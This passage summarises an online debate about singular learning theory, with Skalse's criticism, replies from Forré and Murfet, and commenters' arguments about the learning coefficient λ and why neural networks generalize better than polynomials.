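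Skalse argues that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the map between weights and functions, which together determine which functions a learner favours. Skalse calls the theory's guarantee "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior built into the model. Skalse also argues that assuming networks favour simple functions would explain generalization without the rest of the theory.

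Patrick Forré replied in a comment on the post that λ does depend on the prior, this map and the true distribution, and that a Bayesian learner's error of λ/N is a real result about generalization. Forré is right, but the theorem applies to the polynomial as well as to a neural network, so it cannot explain why one generalizes better than the other until someone works out λ for both.

Daniel Murfet, one of the theory's leading proponents, separated two questions in the discussion of the post. The first is how a model with too many weights can generalize at all, when older formulas penalize every weight. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from open issues such as the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. He said the theory is far from answering this, but reduces much of it to asking why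 λ is low for such networks and data. Skalse agreed that the criticism was about this second question, and accepted the reduction as meaningful.

Other replies tried to connect a low λ with simplicity. One argued that when a smaller network produced the data, spare hidden units leave some weights free. Skalse objected that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network. Another commenter pointed out that in neural networks, unlike in the polynomial, some free directions exist only at certain functions. For example, a ReLU network with one input outputs a chain of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can move along the line without changing the function, so simpler functions leave more freedom. Skalse accepted that this is probably true of neural networks, but it is a fact about their design and does not follow from the general theory.

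The participants also disagreed about the limit of infinite data. Skalse considered it uninteresting because classical theory already guarantees generalization there. Murfet replied that only experiments can show how much data the formulas need, and that the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well in small models with fairly little data. A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, warns that in networks with many weights, the approximation could be wrong by an exponentially large factor with finite data.

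One commenter applied the same criticism to the function-space account. The bound on P(f) applies to any simple map from weights to functions, including polynomials that generalize badly. It explains why complex functions are rare for both polynomials and neural networks, but explaining why neural networks generalize better would require showing that they give a fair share of weight space to more of the useful simple functions. Neural networks do not do this for all such functions, since a short program with a loop can be hard to express in a network without loops.
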